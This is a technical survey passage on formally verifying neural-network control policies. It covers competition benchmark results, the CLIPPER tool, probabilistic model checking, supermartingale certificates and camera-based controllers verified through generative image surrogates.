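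Limiting the size of the numbers does not help. The system can store c as 2⁻ᶜ, which is always between 0 and 1, and halve that value to add 1 to c. The argument does, however, depend on unlimited precision. If each of the three variables is a 64-bit number, a search would eventually finish, but it could have to cover about 6 × 10⁵⁷ states.

Despite the theorem, a verifier can still find failures by checking a horizon of one step, then two, then three, since each of these questions is decidable. This search eventually finds a counterexample if the system is unsafe, but it never ends if the system is safe, so the verifier needs an invariant to prove safety and stop the search.

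However, no single kind of invariant works for every safe system. Suppose every safe piecewise-linear system had an invariant made of finitely many polyhedra with rational coefficients. A verifier could then try all such candidates in turn while also searching for failures over longer and longer horizons. One of the two searches would always succeed, which contradicts the theorem. Some safe systems therefore have no invariant of this kind. The theorem doesn't show that the policies people train produce such systems, and a designer who can't verify one policy can train another.

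### What current tools can solve

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verification tools, has a category for neural networks that control physical systems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives results for five tools on 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the same benchmarks with four of these tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach). Many of the networks learned by imitating another controller instead of by reinforcement learning, but this does not affect how they are verified.

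| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Proof |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advice | 10 s | Proof or counterexample, depending on the starting climb rate |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 5 or 20 s | Proof for all three controllers |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | Proof |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | Proof for one controller, counterexample for the other |
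| Robot navigation | 4 | 6 s | Proof for both controllers |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | Proof only from a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Proof only from a smaller starting set |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proof |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | Proof |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Counterexample |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proof |

A property counts as proved here if at least one tool proved it. All of these results cover only a fixed length of time. The tools also simplified aircraft collision avoidance by fixing how the pilot responds to each piece of advice, whereas the full property covers every permitted response.

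Verifying a system with twelve state variables, such as the quadrotor, is possible but difficult. CORA needed 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour and had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the property only with the starting range of each of six variables reduced to a hundredth of its width.

A proof can be hard to find even when there are few variables, as both benchmarks that remain open have just four. In this version of cart-pole, the network makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the errors build up over so many decisions. CORA found a proof after the starting range of every variable was cut to 40 percent of its original size, which leaves less than 3 percent of the original volume.

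In the docking benchmark, the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the benchmark's difficulty to this nonlinear safety property. At the closest and fastest corner of the starting set, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so even slightly loose bounds produce a false alarm.

The training method can make a policy much easier to verify. One of the two navigation networks was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

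The four tools solved essentially the same problems in 2026 as in 2025. JuliaReach became much faster on several of them, cutting its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The other three tools took about as long as before.

For the single pendulum, the verdict depends on how the environment model treats time. The benchmark specifies that the network updates its action every 0.05 seconds, and three tools prove that the pendulum then reaches the required range of angles in time and stays there. immrax instead assumes that the network reacts continuously, and under that assumption it finds a counterexample.

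### Splitting the dynamics as well as the network

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al., September 2026) combines the remedies for growing bounds in a program called CLIPPER. The program treats the whole horizon as one large network, with a copy of the policy followed by an enclosure of the dynamics for each time step, so it can propagate bounds through both together.

To fit the dynamics into this scheme, CLIPPER needs a flat lower and upper bound for each nonlinear formula. It starts from a grid of points p with known lower bounds L(p), chosen so that the surface joining them stays below the formula. For any slope a, it then sets

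b = min over all grid points p of (L(p) − a · p).

The linear function a · x + b is below the surface, and therefore below the formula. This holds for any slope a, so the program can adjust a to get the tightest bound without making it unsound. Upper bounds work the same way.

CLIPPER first encloses the states at each step in a box, discarding how they depend on earlier states. If this fails to prove the property, it calculates bounds that keep these relationships for the steps where the check failed. If the bounds are still too loose, it uses branch and bound, which can split the starting set, the state at a later step or the input range of a single neuron. On two benchmarks, splitting both starting and later states reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 compared with splitting only starting states, using 96 pieces in each case.

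Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition. It proved six of the eight properties that hold and calculated reachable sets for the four problems whose properties are false. CORA solved eight of the 12, immrax seven and CROWN-Reach four. On the unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, CORA took 13, and OvertPoly, an earlier tool that uses enclosures similar to CLIPPER's, took more than an hour. CLIPPER was probably slower than CORA because the unicycle turns, which causes the wrapping effect in CLIPPER's boxes. No tool solved the quadrotor or the docking problem.

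These results are not directly comparable with the competition's, because Akinwande and colleagues approximated continuous motion in discrete steps, using Euler's method. This can change whether a property is true, as well as how hard it is to prove. The properties for the single pendulum and two of the rotating-weight problems were proved in the competition but are false in the Euler version. CORA verified the quadrotor in continuous time but not in discrete steps.

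CLIPPER chooses each split by estimating which one would tighten the bounds most. On these benchmarks it split only states, never neurons, because most of the looseness came from the dynamics. Only seven of the 500 neurons in the unicycle's network could be either on or off in the first pass. The networks in this competition have at most about a thousand neurons, so the main source of looseness could be different for larger ones.

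## Environments with randomness

The proofs so far either assume the environment responds in one fixed way or allow any response within stated limits, without using the probability of each response. When wind, slippery ground or a failing motor affects the agent at random, "the agent never fails" can mean three different things, and each requires different information from the environment model.

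| Meaning | What the model must supply |
|---|---|
| Safe for every disturbance in a bounded set | Bounds on the disturbance |
| Safe with probability one | Which outcomes are possible, leaving out those with probability zero |
| Fails with probability at most p within H steps | The probability of each outcome, or limits on it |

The corridor with pushes shows the difference between being safe for every push and being safe with probability one. An earlier section proved that the agent is safe for every push of up to 1 unit in either direction, and that proof holds however likely each push is. If the policy is changed so that the agent also moves forward when it is at exactly 8, a push of exactly 1 carries it from 8 to 10, so the agent is no longer safe for every push. But if all pushes between −1 and 1 are equally likely, a push of exactly 1 has probability zero, and the agent is still safe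 with probability one.

For safety properties, the two meanings rarely differ outside such borderline cases. They coincide in a finite model where every listed outcome has a positive probability, because any path to an unsafe state then has a positive probability too. They differ much more for liveness properties. Suppose an agent on ice slips half the time and needs one successful step to reach its goal. It could slip forever, but it eventually reaches the goal with probability one.

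### Noise without a limit

Engineers often model noise with a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, in which small pushes are the most common but pushes of any size are possible. No policy in the corridor is then safe for every disturbance, because a large enough push carries the agent into the wall from any position.

Suppose the pushes are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. An agent just below 8 moves forward to just below 9, where a push of slightly more than 1, or about two standard deviations, takes it to the wall. The probability of failing on this step is about 2.3 percent. An agent at exactly 8 moves back to 7, where only a push of at least 3, or six standard deviations, takes it to the wall. This happens about once in a billion such steps. Between 7 and 10, the risk is lowest at 8. The agent always drifts back to this region, so over unlimited time it hits the wall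 with probability one.

A proof for bounded pushes is still useful here. If the agent is safe for every push of up to 1, it can fail only after a larger push, and therefore

P(failure within H steps) ≤ H · P(|d| > 1).

With a standard deviation of 0.5, P(|d| > 1) is 4.6 percent, and the bound guarantees nothing after 22 steps. With a standard deviation of 1/6, P(|d| > 1) is about two in a billion, and the agent survives a million steps with a probability of at least 99.8 percent. The calculation needs only the probability of a large push, but it needs a very accurate value.

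### How small risks accumulate

If the risk of failure is q at every step, whatever happened before, the agent survives H steps with probability

(1 − q)ᴴ, which is about e^(−qH) for small q.

If an agent has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, its chance of completing a million steps without failure is about 37 percent. An agent that makes ten decisions per second takes a million steps in 28 hours. To keep its total risk below 1 percent over that time, the risk per step must be at most about one in a hundred million.

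A failure probability means little without a horizon, because risk accumulates over time. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues list this accumulation among the field's open problems. They say worst-case methods either miss low-probability events over long horizons or over-approximate them excessively.

### Known and unknown probabilities

Randomness by itself does not prevent a proof. Take the corridor with whole-number positions and let the agent start at 7. Suppose a forward move carries it 1 unit with probability 0.99 and 3 units with probability 0.01, while backward moves always carry it 1 unit. Let Pₖ(s) be the probability of failure within k steps from state s. It is 1 in an unsafe state, P₀(s) is 0 in a safe one, and otherwise

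Pₖ(s) = Σ P(s → s′) · Pₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. From 7 the agent either slips into the wall or goes to 8 and then back to 7. In 100 steps it makes 50 forward moves, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 percent. This number is exact for the model, and a proof that the agent fails in at most 40 percent of attempts is as rigorous as any proof about a deterministic corridor.

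The model does not need exact probabilities. If the chance of a slip is known only to be at most 0.01, 39.5 percent is an upper bound.

If nothing is known about the probabilities of the environment's random outcomes, the agent's probability of failure cannot be bounded. A program that only draws random next positions does not supply those probabilities unless someone analyses its code, because a sample of its outputs, like a set of test runs, can miss a rare outcome.

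### Turning the closed loop into a finite model

The sum for Pₖ(s) works for a finite number of states. *Probabilistic model checking*, which an earlier section described for small games, automates it. Cart-pole has infinitely many states, so a verifier first has to group them.

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for cart-pole and for a pendulum that has to stay upright. The dynamics are known and deterministic, but the agent's actions are "sticky", meaning that with probability 0.2 an action happens twice within one time step. Their program, MOSAIC, works as follows:

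1. Cover the starting states with boxes.
2. Split each box into parts so that the network chooses the same action throughout each part, using bounds on the network's output.
3. For each part, calculate a box that contains all next states if the action happens once and another if it happens twice. Record the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.
4. Continue from the new boxes until the horizon. If a box overlaps the unsafe states, count it as a failure.

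The result is a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each random step follows a choice. Here the choice is which part of the box contains the true state. The model checker, PRISM, calculates the failure probability for the worst choice at each step, so its result is an upper bound on the true probability.

A corridor with a faulty motor shows how loose this bound can be. Suppose each move happens three times in a row with probability 0.2, and the starting box is [6, 8). The agent moves forward and ends up in [7, 9) with probability 0.8 or in [9, 11) with probability 0.2. The second box overlaps the wall, so it counts as a failure. From [7, 9), the worst part is [7, 8), where the next move fails with probability 0.2. The calculated risk over two steps is

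0.2 + 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.36.

No actual starting state is that dangerous. From [7, 8) the agent risks failure only on its first move, with probability 0.2. From [6, 7) it risks failure only on its second move, with a total probability of 0.16. Splitting the starting box at 7 gives both probabilities exactly. MOSAIC refines its model the same way, splitting the starting boxes with high calculated risks and repeating the analysis.

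Bacci and Parker applied this to networks with three layers of 64 units and a horizon of seven steps. The pendulum's model grew from about 160,000 states to about 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement and took roughly 50 minutes. Cart-pole needed up to 75,000 states and 30 minutes. In part of the pendulum's starting region, the upper bound on the probability of failure was zero, so an agent that starts there cannot fail within seven steps, whatever faults occur. For cart-pole, the bound was close to zero in large parts of the starting region.

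Seven steps is only 0.14 seconds of balancing at the usual 0.02 seconds per step. Two possible outcomes per step produce 128 sequences of faults in seven steps and about a million in twenty, even without splitting any boxes. Some sequences lead to the same boxes, but the model still grows quickly.

### Policies that choose at random

Some policies give each action a probability and draw an action at random using those probabilities. This helps during training and against opponents who could exploit a predictable agent. Such a policy can give the same action different probabilities in two nearby states, so a box of states no longer has a single probability for each outcome.

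Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give each transition a range of probabilities. The network produces a score zⱼ for each action j, and the action's probability is e^(zⱼ) divided by the sum of this quantity over all actions. If solvers find that each score zᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ throughout a box, the probability of action j there is at most

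e^(uⱼ) / (e^(uⱼ) + Σ e^(lᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the other actions. The formula in the paper has 1 − lᵢ where lᵢ should be, presumably a misprint. With two actions whose scores are exactly 0 and −3, it would limit the first action's probability to 2 percent, although the true value is 95 percent.

If the range for some action is too wide, the program splits the box. It can also use octagons or other shapes instead of boxes, and it can save time by merging a new set into an earlier one that contains it. Cruise control is the same task as in the previous section. In the bouncing-ball task, the agent fails if the ball stops bouncing.

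| System | Steps | Loosest bound on failure | Tightest bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small starting set | 20 | 0 (1 minute) | 0 (1 minute) |
| Bouncing ball, large starting set | 20 | 0.63 (30 minutes) | 0 (33 minutes) |
| Cruise control | 7 | 0.62 (29 minutes) | 0.031 (152 minutes) |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.057 (71 minutes) | 0.057 (69 minutes) |

For the ball with the large starting set, boxes gave a bound of 63 percent, while octagons proved that the ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps. A high bound may therefore result from the shape of the sets rather than from the policy. The horizons are typically the longest the program could handle in three hours, and most of that time went into building the model. The earlier work on cruise control proved safety for unlimited time, but for policies without randomness.

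### Supermartingale certificates

Barrier functions avoid following the agent step by step, and they have a counterpart for random environments. It is a function V that assigns a number to every state, such that

1. V(s) ≥ 0 for every state s that the agent can reach;
2. V(s) ≤ 1 for every starting state s;
3. V(s) ≥ 1/p for every unsafe state s;
4. wherever V(s) is below 1/p, the expected value of V after the next step is at most V(s).

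Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises in expectation a *supermartingale*. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, state the same conditions with p as the probability of staying safe, so their threshold is 1/(1 − p).

If such a V exists, the agent fails with probability at most p. To see why, follow the agent for H steps, but stop as soon as V reaches 1/p. Let q be the probability that this happens. V starts at 1 or less and does not rise in expectation, so its expected value at the end is at most 1. With probability q, V is then at least 1/p, and otherwise it is at least 0. Its expected value is therefore at least q/p, which gives

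q/p ≤ 1, or q ≤ p.

When the environment is random, a proof can limit the probability of failure by using a function V that assigns each state a non-negative number. Suppose V is at most 1 in the starting state and at least 1/p in every unsafe state, and its expected value after each step is no higher than its current value. Then the probability that the agent ever reaches an unsafe state is at most p, however long it runs. In the same way, a gambler who starts with one coin, plays only fair games and never goes into debt has at most a 1 percent chance of ever owning 100 coins.

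For example, let x be an agent's distance from its target. At each step, x is multiplied by 0.5 or 1.4 with equal probability. The agent starts with x at most 1 and fails if x reaches 100. The average factor is 0.95, so V(x) = x meets all four conditions with p = 0.01. The agent can fail, since fourteen increases in a row take x from 1 to 111, but the probability that it ever does is at most 1 percent. The function V(x) = x^1.4 also works, since the average of 0.5^1.4 and 1.4^1.4 is 0.99, and it lowers the bound to 0.16 percent.

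The corridor with Gaussian pushes has no such function for any p below 1, because the agent eventually fails with probability one. If we weaken the condition to let the expected value of V rise by up to c at each step, the same argument shows that the probability of failure within H steps is at most p(1 + cH).

These functions cannot prove that the failure probability is exactly zero, since 1/p is undefined at p = 0. For that case, Mallik and Žikelić recommend an ordinary barrier function, which proves safety for every possible outcome.

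### Finding and checking a certificate

The verifier needs the distribution of the noise to check condition 4, because an expected value depends on how likely each outcome is. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, divide the possible noise values into cells. They multiply the probability of each cell by an upper bound on V after noise from that cell, then add the results to get an upper bound on the expected value of V. They assume that the noise is bounded, that its distribution is known, and that neither the dynamics nor the policy makes sudden jumps.

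In this method, one program trains a neural network to serve as V, and a second program checks it on a grid of states, with a margin for the states in between. If the check fails, the second program either refines the grid or returns counterexamples for more training. The training may also adjust the policy. The method's version of condition 4 requires V to fall by at least a fixed amount until the agent reaches a target, so the certificate proves that the agent reaches the target without entering an unsafe state first.

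Very small failure probabilities make this difficult. For p equal to one in a million, V must rise from 1 at the start to a million in the unsafe states. Such a steep function needs large margins between grid points, and so a very fine grid. Badings and colleagues instead train the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. In one of their examples, this allows grid cells more than 60 times as wide in every dimension. With four state variables, that would mean about 13 million times fewer cells. They report proofs for success probabilities of up to 99.9999 percent.

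The systems in more recent work are small. *VeRecycle* (2025), which reuses certificates after a system has changed, has an example system with two state variables, the coordinates of a point on a 3-by-3 square.

Mallik and Žikelić deal with probabilities that depend on unknown parameters. They treat each parameter as an extra state variable that never changes, so one certificate can cover a whole range of values. Their experiments use random walks, and the one that they work through in the paper has a single state variable and two parameters:

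s′ = s + a + u₁ + u₂ · r.

Here a is the action, u₁ and u₂ are the parameters, and r is a random number between −0.75 and 0.25. The walk starts between 2 and 3. For u₂ = 1 and any u₁ between 0.25 and 0.5, their program proved that an agent that always chooses a = 0.6 reaches 90 with a probability of at least 0.9. This case is easy because even the worst r moves the agent forward by at least 0.1, so it is certain to arrive. The certificate still shows that one formula can cover infinitely many environments, one for each value of u₁.

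Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, propose getting the certificate from reinforcement learning itself. Many training methods estimate a *value function*, the total reward that the agent can expect from each state, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. If the agent earns 1 point for each step in a target set and nothing elsewhere, the value can never exceed 1/(1 − γ). It also rises on average as the agent approaches the target. Therefore

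W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − value(s)

is never negative and falls on average until the agent arrives. Abate and colleagues prove that, with suitable rewards, such a W certifies properties that hold with probability one, including that the agent reaches a target again and again. The theorem assumes that the policy really has the property and that the expected time to reach the rewarded states is bounded. A value function that a network has learned would also contain errors, so a verifier would have to check W separately. In their experiments, the team calculated the values exactly on a finite grid world and confirmed the results with PRISM.

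### Guarantees from sampled trajectories

If the distribution is unknown, one can still sample trajectories. The 3/n bound is the simplest guarantee based on sampling. Others bound the failure probability from both sides or identify a region of states from which failure is rare. Marzari and colleagues describe the results as "formal confidence guarantees rather than absolute safety".

A guarantee based on a sample involves two kinds of probability. In Prashant and Easwaran's bounds, for example, the range describes how often the agent fails, while the confidence level accounts for the chance that the sample was unrepresentative. At 95 percent confidence, about one such analysis in twenty may give a range that doesn't contain the true failure rate. A proof from a known distribution has no confidence level because it doesn't depend on a sample.

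Sampling has two advantages over the other methods. It needs only a simulator or the real system, and the number of runs it needs, as in the 3/n bound, does not depend on the number of state variables. Prashant and Easwaran also label whole trajectories, rather than single states, as safe or unsafe, so their method can handle rules such as a limit on a car's average speed over some period.

Like the 3/n bound, these guarantees require independent runs and the same probabilities in operation as in the sample. They also usually apply to an average over starting states, which can hide a few dangerous ones. Probabilistic model checking and supermartingale certificates give a bound that holds for every allowed start.

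## Agents that act on camera images

The policies verified so far receive a few numbers, such as a position and a speed. Many robots and cars receive camera images instead. The unsafe set consists of states, because a crash depends on where the car is, but the policy bases its action on thousands of pixel values. A proof has to link states to images, so the environment model must describe which images the camera can produce in each state.

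Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, let the map from states to observations, here called h, also depend on conditions ξ, such as light and weather. In state s, the camera then produces the image h(s, ξ). Leaving out other disturbances, the possible next states are

next(s) = { f(s, π(h(s, ξ))) : ξ ∈ Ξ },

where Ξ contains all the conditions that the agent may meet. If the agent sees its exact state, h(s, ξ) is simply s.

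### The corridor with a misjudged position

Suppose the corridor agent estimates its position from camera images, and the estimate is never wrong by more than e. The agent still moves forward when the estimate is below 8 and back otherwise.

- It can move forward only if its true position is below 8 + e, so it ends up below 9 + e.
- It can move back only if its true position is at least 8 − e, so it ends up at 7 − e or above.

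If e is at most 1, the interval [0, 10) is an inductive invariant and the agent never hits the wall. If e is larger, the agent can hit the wall. With e = 1.2, for example, an agent at 8.1 may take its position for 7.9 and move to 9.1. If it then takes 9.1 for 7.9, it moves to 10.1.

The proof needs the limit on e to hold for every image the camera can produce between 0 and 10. A small average error is not enough, because a couple of bad images at the wrong moment can cause a collision.

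### Why a camera has no formula

For a self-driving car, the corresponding requirement might be that the network detects another car 5 metres ahead in every image that shows one. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) uses this example to show the difficulty. The images depend on the distance, but also on the other car's paint, the weather and everything else on the road, and nobody has a mathematical description of all the possible images.

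Checking all possible pixel values instead would not work. Even a tiny grayscale image of 8 by 16 pixels has 128 pixel values, and splitting the range of each in half gives 2¹²⁸ boxes, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Nearly all of these boxes contain only images of visual noise, and the policy may do anything on such images.

A robustness check starts from one real image and lets each pixel vary slightly. This covers sensor noise but not the changes that matter most on a road. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel. A limit on pixel changes loose enough to include the image from the new angle would also include countless images that no camera would take.

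### Estimating the state first

In Bastani and colleagues' analysis of Atari Pong, the decision tree receives numbers extracted from the image, so a proof about the tree would not cover the extraction step. If that step gets the ball's position wrong, the proof does not apply to the game.

Separating the two steps is still useful because the corridor proof holds for any perception program whose error is at most 1, so engineers can replace the program without repeating the proof. However, someone has to show that the new program meets the limit, which requires knowing which images can occur.

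A single limit for all states can also be stricter than necessary. At position 3 in the corridor, neither move brings the agent near the wall, so even a huge error does no harm. Errors can cause an immediate collision only at position 9 or higher. An analysis of perception, control and dynamics together can take this into account.

### Generated images of a runway

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaced the camera with a neural network that produces images, called a *perception surrogate*. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) The surrogate came from a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, which trains two networks against each other: a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to distinguish them from real ones.

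The generator g receives the state s and a few random numbers z, called *latent variables*, which account for the differences between images taken in the same state. Feeding its output into the policy gives

π(g(s, z)),

a single network that goes from a handful of numbers to an action. A verifier can analyse it with the methods for agents that see their state, treating z as a disturbance.

The team applied this to an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second, guided by a camera on its wing. The state is the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. A network estimates both from the image, and the steering angle is calculated from these estimates as −0.74p − 0.44θ. The training data were 10,000 images from a flight simulator, cropped and shrunk to 8 by 16 grayscale pixels. The first generator was too complex for the verification tool, so the team trained a smaller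 ReLU network to reproduce its images. The smaller network has two latent variables, meant to capture differences along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible.

The verifier divided the states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, it calculated the range of steering angles over all latent values and then every cell the aircraft could reach next. It proved that an aircraft with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway wherever it starts across the runway's width. In the undecided cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge, points outwards and probably has no room to turn. For starts within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the correct heading, the reachable set shrank to a small region near the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds, so this part of the result has no time limit.

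### How much of reality the generator covers

The proof covers every image that the generator can produce. Like any environment model, the generator may include cases that cannot occur in reality, though these can cause false alarms. Leaving out real images is more dangerous, because the proof then does not cover situations that the aircraft will meet.

Katz and colleagues therefore measured *recall*, the share of real images that the generator can nearly reproduce. For a training image oᵢ taken in state sᵢ, they calculated

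dᵢ = min over z of ‖g(sᵢ, z) − oᵢ‖,

the distance to the closest image that the generator can make for that state. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1. Recall at distance r is the share of training images with dᵢ at most r.

Using this measure, the team found a serious fault in an alternative generator that they had trained directly against the discriminator. This generator seemed to produce only views from between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would have left out much of the runway. The generator that imitated the larger network had much better recall.

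Katz and colleagues calculated recall on training images, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and left other weather and times of day to future work. Good recall therefore does not prove that the surrogate covers all the images the camera could produce. Even when the distance between a camera image and a surrogate image is small, the policy may act differently on the two.

The limits on the latent variables also depend partly on judgement. In training they ranged from −1 to 1, but the first verification results showed that the generator often produced odd images near the ends. The team narrowed the range to between −0.8 and 0.8, which barely affected recall. The proof does not cover images outside the new range, and nobody can say which runway conditions they would correspond to.

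### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues wanted to use larger images and networks, for which the original method was too imprecise. That method combines the range of positions with the range of steering angles as if they were independent, then rounds the result up to whole cells at every step. Cai and colleagues instead joined the generator, policy and dynamics into one network and chained several time steps before rounding. On the runway, the final reachable set was 661 cells with the original method, 383 with the joined network over one step, and 240 over two. Chaining two steps instead of one raised the computing time from 51 hours to almost 4,000.

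In the second task, a car has to stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state consists of the distance to that vehicle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres per second. This state space is divided into 10,000 cells. The policy estimates the distance from a 32-by-32 image, receives the true speed and chooses 20 times per second how hard to brake. The image generator has four latent variables.

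When it calculated one step at a time, the verifier could not prove any cell safe, even one for a car almost 60 metres away and barely moving. Each cell covers a range of 0.6 metres in distance and 0.3 metres per second in speed. A car in the slowest row moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but if it starts at the near edge of its cell, it crosses into the next one. The verifier rounds the result to whole cells, so the calculated set then includes every position in that cell, at any speed up to 0.3 metres per second. This repeats at each step, and after a hundred steps the set includes a collision.

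Chaining two steps proved 384 cells safe, and chaining three raised that number to 2,669. Simulations with the generator found failures in 3,463 others, which left 3,868 undecided. When the agent made only ten decisions per second, it braked slightly worse but was easier to verify, because the car moved further between roundings. This left 7.4 percent of the cells undecided.

### Calculating the image from geometry

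In simple scenes, a formula can replace the learned generator. For example, suppose a black bar covers everything to the left of x in a row of white pixels, each 1 unit wide. If x is between 3.2 and 3.4, the bar covers a fraction x − 3 of the pixel from 3 to 4, so that pixel's darkness is between 20 and 40 percent. Every pixel to its left is black and every pixel to its right is white. The formula therefore gives a small, exactly known set of images for a small range of states, without any training data.

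Estornell and colleagues extend this idea to scenes with several moving parts. They assign each part a mask, which marks its pixels, and a movement that depends on the state. In a task with two linked arms, for instance, the first arm rotates about a fixed point, while the second rotates and also moves with the end of the first. The rule for placing a part in front of a background is

pixel = mask × part + (1 − mask) × background.

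The verifier calculates linear bounds on each moving part, combines them with this rule and continues through the policy and dynamics.

The team tested the method on cart-pole, a pendulum and the linked arms, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. The method gave useful reachable sets for several steps, though they became looser over time. Calculating the bounds on a full-size image took about 4 seconds for the pendulum and 26 for the arms.

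These reachable sets contain every state the simulated system can reach, which a learned generator cannot guarantee. The method requires a scene made of separate objects with known shapes and movements, and the experiments did not vary the lighting. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that applying the result to a real scene would also require a guarantee that the simulation matches that scene.

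### One image for each state

A learned surrogate is much easier to analyse without latent variables. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a *world model*, a network that learns to generate an environment's observations. This model is deterministic, so each state produces exactly one image.

The model can be less accurate for most of the background, which does not affect the policy's action. To find the pixels that do, small patches of each training image were covered and the change in the action was measured. These pixels counted more in training. A second training term penalised any difference between the policy's action on the generated image and its action on the real one. In a task where a car has to get out of a valley, this term cut the average error in the action from 0.248 to 0.018.

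The second term can have too much weight. At a thousand times the weight Geng and colleagues chose, the mean squared error of the images was roughly 3 to 14 times as large, while the actions improved only modestly or got slightly worse. They explain that the model then fits the policy instead of the camera.

On four tasks, including cart-pole and emergency braking, they calculated bounds on the margin by which the agent meets its goal. The bounds were 1.9 to 69 times as wide with a GAN as with the deterministic model. Tasks like cart-pole favour the deterministic model because the simulator always draws the same picture for the same state, so the GAN's latent variables add variation that does not exist. On a real road, the same distance can produce many different images. The deterministic model includes only one, so a proof based on it does not cover changes in the light.

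Even without latent variables, the images and policy together caused between 67 and 78 percent of the looseness on average. In CLIPPER's benchmarks, where the policy receives the state directly, most of the looseness came from the dynamics. Splitting the starting set helps, but a single image does not show which variables to split. For example, the cart's speed is not visible in one image, but it determines where the cart will be in the next. Geng and colleagues therefore choose the variable whose split most changes the policy's actions over the whole simulated run. In the same computing time, this left 8 percent of the cart-pole starts undecided, compared with 22 percent when every variable was split. In a braking task with uncertain brake strength, 56 percent remained undecided.

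### Faithful or simple enough to analyse

A surrogate has to be rich enough to include the images the camera can produce, yet simple enough for a verifier to calculate useful bounds, and these aims conflict. The taxiing study shrank its images to 128 pixels and replaced its generator with a smaller one. For colour images of the braking scene, Cai and colleagues used a GAN with 3.9 million parameters. When Akinwande and colleagues tried to verify the system with this GAN at 20 decisions per second, the problem did not fit in the memory of an H100, a processor built for AI.

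Another problem with GANs, which more computing power would not solve, is that their latent variables have no physical meaning. To cover "all conditions", the verifier needs a range for each variable, but a range from −0.01 to 0.01 does not correspond to dusk, fog or any other condition that someone could check on the road.

The braking study shows how little such a range may cover. Its verifier lets each of the four latent variables vary between −0.01 and 0.01. According to the published architecture, the generator draws them from a standard Gaussian distribution, so a single value falls in that range about 0.8 percent of the time, and all four do about four times in a billion. The proof therefore covers a tiny fraction of the variation the generator was designed to produce, and there is no way to translate that fraction into weather or lighting conditions.

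### Latent variables with a physical meaning

Akinwande and colleagues give their world model measurable latent variables. The colour braking task has only one, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon. They recorded 240 drives in the driving simulator CARLA, each with a fixed sun height, and trained the model to reproduce each frame from the state and the sun height.

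The state determines the layout of the image. The latent variable z then adjusts each channel h, one layer of the image or of the features from which the model builds it:

h → (1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z).

The functions γ and β are linear apart from a constant, so a verifier can bound the result fairly easily. The same adjustment applies to the whole channel, which suits changes in overall brightness and colour, but a shadow that moves across the road as the sun sinks would probably be harder to reproduce.

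The model has about 29,000 parameters and trains in half a minute, but it reproduced unseen frames better than the GAN, which has 3.9 million. It scored 0.82 on a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.49 for the GAN. A simpler surrogate can therefore also be more faithful, at least in this scene. The comparison is limited because the GAN's training data are not public and may have looked different.

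During verification, the sun height may take any value at every step, even though the real sun barely moves during a braking manoeuvre. This makes the proof harder, but a successful proof also covers a constant sun. The result is a testable claim that the car stops in time at any sun height, provided that the model's images match the camera's.

### What "resolved" means in the braking results

Akinwande and colleagues call a cell resolved if they have proved it safe or found a failure in it. They first look for failures by simulating runs from thousands of starting points in each cell. For the remaining cells, they calculate reachable sets forwards from the start, split cells where necessary, and work backwards from the collision to find the states that could lead to it.

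| Images | Decisions per second | Surrogate | Verified by | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | 20 | GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grayscale | 20 | GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour | 10 | GAN | Cai and colleagues | 5,707 | 3,517 | 776 |
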